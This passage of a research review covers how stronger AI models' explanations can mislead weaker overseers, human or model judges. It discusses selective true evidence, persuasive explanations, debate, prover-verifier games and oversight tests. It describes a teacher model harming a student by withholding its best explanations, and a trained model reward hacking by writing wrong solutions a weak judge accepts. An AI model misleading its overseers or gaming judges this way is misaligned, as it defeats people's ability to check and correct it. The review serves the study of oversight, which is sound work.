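A teacher can do harm through its choice of which explanations to give, and this is hard to detect because no single explanation has to be written in bad faith. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, some of the teacher's ordinary explanations contained errors, so the student was not misled by true statements alone. Later experiments come closer to misleading a student with only true statements.

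In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models social media posts that were each true but were selected and arranged to suggest a rumor they didn't establish. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. Some of the rumors may have been true, so the models' error was treating them as established. Warning the models when no single post directly supported a rumor raised their decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 points.

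A model with a goal may keep inconvenient facts unless someone tells it to leave them out. In *JANUS* (2026), Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou gave models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and asked for a summary that served an institution's aims. The models rarely omitted more of the unfavorable facts than in a neutral summary, but they tended to put the favorable facts earlier and describe the facts in more flattering terms. The study didn't measure whether this changed anyone's decision.

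Accurate claims can mislead people too, though less than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 4.6 points when the instructions required accurate arguments.

Part of that reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, although about 6% of its claims were still false. False claims therefore added more to the effect here than in the strawberry experiment. GPT-4o could invent convincing evidence, which Flan-T5-XL probably could not, and nearly all the theories were false, so there was less true evidence to select from.

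People can learn to discount a teacher that keeps misleading them, but the StrategyQA student could not, because it received each question in a fresh prompt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of two-choice reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and participants were no better at resisting the assistant that was always wrong.

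## What the results say about weaker overseers of stronger models

A person judging a stronger system's work often has little to go on except that system's own explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday oversight is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The StrategyQA student was in a similar position because it had to answer from whatever facts the teacher supplied. Saha and colleagues saw the connection and warned about agents that adopt a model's explanations "with unwarranted trust in their correctness".

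Methods that help a weaker overseer judge a stronger system's work are called scalable oversight. The teaching experiment is relevant to the hope that an overseer will judge better after reading a stronger model's reasoning, though it didn't test any of these methods.

### When the weaker model supplies the labels or the text

Weak-to-strong generalization sounds similar, but the help flows from the weak model to the strong one. A weak model labels training examples, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels in the hope that it will end up better than its source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success as a share of the performance gap:

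share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

GPT-4, when trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. The strong model doesn't explain anything in this setup. Hase, who co-authored the teaching experiment, writes in the slides *Scalable Reward Learning* that scalable oversight improves people's ability to evaluate, while weak-to-strong generalization needs the model to "just generalize correctly".

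In a more recent test, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train on weak labels. They recovered 97% of the gap between two small Qwen models, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, possibly because it was suited to the small models it was developed on.

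A weak model can also pass text to a stronger one, as the smaller Flan-T5 and LLaMA models did in 2023. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a weak teacher and a stronger student take turns extending one chain of thought, and then the student wrote the answer. The teacher trained with a frozen copy of itself and was rewarded when the copy's final answer was correct. The stronger student, Qwen3-4B, took no part in the training.

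| Teacher (Qwen3-1.7B) | Student's accuracy, mathematics (%) | Student's accuracy, logical reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained to help a partner | 96.1 | 82.8 |

The untrained teacher lowered the student's accuracy, as weak teachers had in 2023. Training the teacher to solve problems alone raised its own mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8% but made it a worse partner. Only training on its partner's results removed most of the harm. The differences are small. Each column covers 128 questions, and the gain in logical reasoning is two questions. Liang and colleagues also used these questions to decide which version of the teacher to keep.

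Larger models gained more. A trained teacher raised Kimi K2.6's accuracy on abstract grid puzzles by 11.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the procedure, because the student with a teacher was prompted for an answer when the reasoning reached its length limit, while the student working alone had to stop and answer without a prompt.

### Where the student is unlike an overseer

The student answers questions, whereas an overseer usually sees a proposed answer and decides whether to accept it. An overseer can therefore make two mistakes, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, and the student's accuracy doesn't measure either.

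An overseer can also set the explanation aside, ask a question, or look something up. The StrategyQA student could do none of these things, and nobody argued the other side, so an overseer with these options ought to be harder to mislead.

The harmful teacher also needed the gold answers, which looks like the most artificial part of the experiment. This may become less artificial, because a system much more capable than its overseer will often produce the right answer without being given it.

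The harmful teacher needed to leave many questions unexplained, which suggests that an overseer could block this strategy by requiring an explanation every time. That wouldn't stop a system that varies the quality of its explanations instead.

### Whether better models write reasoning that is easier to check

Roytburg and colleagues tested something closer to the overseer's problem. They gave two weak models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, openings of different lengths from stronger models' reasoning. Their measure, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over all the openings, so reasoning scores well if it helps early and keeps helping.

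A model's accuracy had a weak negative correlation with its transfer utility, but there were exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B did poorly, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came third of the 12 models in accuracy and first in transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1, about as accurate as Kimi, came third in transfer utility. Both write at length, and longer reasoning tended to transfer better. Length doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation with accuracy only moved from −0.39 to −0.37 when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for it. A very capable model can evidently write reasoning that a weak one can use, but capability doesn't guarantee it.

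Checking someone's reasoning differs from finishing it, so Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. Some of the incorrect pieces were natural failures. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer midway and carried it through to the end.

On competition mathematics, transfer utility correlated strongly with the checker's precision (the share of its alarms that were justified), at 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, the checker raised fewer false alarms about reasoning with high transfer utility, but didn't catch more of the inserted errors. On graduate-level science questions, transfer utility predicted nothing once length was taken into account.

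Roytburg and colleagues attribute the science result to missing knowledge. A weak checker can redo a sum but can't derive a chemistry fact from the text it is given. The correlations come from only a dozen models and don't show that making reasoning more transferable would make it easier to check.

### Plausible explanations make judges readier to accept

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the overseer's decision directly by showing 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asking whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer the same and changed the explanation given with it. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the chain of thought written with the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

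| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9 | 12.6 |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion, so the persuasion techniques added nothing on average. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations and is far more capable than Flan-T5-XL, so lack of skill is a less likely reason here than it was for the false explanations of 2023.

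The judges also rejected fewer right answers. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply readier to accept, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means it accepts more readily. Calculated from the average rates in the table, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 with a plain justification, and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and also found a clear shift toward acceptance but no clear change in discrimination.

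Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because the judges' extra mistakes on wrong answers were nearly offset by fewer mistakes on right ones. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted 10% when the added text had a similar form but no substance, so the content of the explanation evidently mattered.

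Explanations didn't make two of the judges worse at rejecting wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and at least 63.5% with one, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. But being better at answering the questions didn't reliably protect a judge. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 14 at answering them, lost 8 to 10 points, while Luna answered only 47.2% correctly itself. Explanations also did sway Luna on a second dataset. Even on easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

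People show some of the same tendency. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 participants whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw explanations followed right advice more often than those who didn't (74.6% against 69.9%) but were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7% against 40.0%). Their accuracy was about 3 points higher because they accepted more advice and most of it was right. Some people follow a model's advice with little or no explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

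### A second model that argues back

In debate, proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Consultancy is more like the teaching experiment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

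There is fairly good evidence that debate helps human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, in front of people who had already chosen between two statements. Debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

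The improvement is real, but it slightly overstates how much debate helped. The people who heard a debate started below chance, so they had more to correct, and they finished not far above the 50% that guessing would score. The two groups differed by about 9 points at the end.

When models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

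*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge ruled on the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models compared with a single adviser, cutting the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. It hardly affected the rejection of right ones. A critic can thus correct the fault that Cai and colleagues found in judges who hear only one side.

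In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had seen a critique, tending to summarize the objections as though they were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

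A judge's weaknesses matter more when its verdicts are used to train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was about 2 points higher with the critic (74.7% against 72.6%), and it lasted longer. That matters because, without the correct answers, nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

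The critic also had to be restricted, because in early trials it won almost every argument by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

### Training explanations to be checkable

Developers could instead train a model to write explanations that a weak verifier can check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes both honest solutions and wrong ones meant to look correct, and a smaller model learns to tell them apart. This should make the solutions easier to verify, since the verifier has learned to reject misleading ones. But in the version that Kirchner and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model solved 60% of grade-school arithmetic problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

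Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. During training, convincing the verifier raises the translator's reward when the solver is right and lowers it when the solver is wrong, so the translator's text should make wrong answers easier to spot. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained similarly to the 2024 one.

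These figures show that the solutions stay accurate after translation, but not how much easier they are to check. Kim and Lee found the translated solutions shorter and better organized, but didn't test them on people. The method also needs gold answers for training, and the translated text is not the reasoning that produced the answer.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a reward that doesn't require a verifier. Other models continue a model's partial reasoning, and the model gets a higher reward when they reach its answer. The assumption is that sound reasoning leads different models to the same answer. But unsound reasoning can do that too. Pal, Bau and Singh found that models given the same text converged on wrong answers. Rewarding agreement could therefore make explanations more persuasive without making them more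 reliable.

### Testing advice on cases with known answers

An overseer can find out whether explanations help by first testing them on cases with known answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest using such cases before deployment to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The admission test for lessons applied the same principle to teaching by keeping only lessons that raised a student's success on practice tasks.

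Tests of weaker overseers should report wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, accuracy alone would have made the explanations look almost harmless. Reporting the two errors separately can also show whether a simple instruction is worth adding. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point, so an instruction that helps one judge may not help another.

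The harmful teacher is a harder problem because its explanations would have passed an ordinary test. They did harm only when it withheld the most useful ones. A test on known answers would therefore have to let the system decide when to explain, as it would in use, and compare the overseer's verdicts across all the cases, including the unexplained ones.
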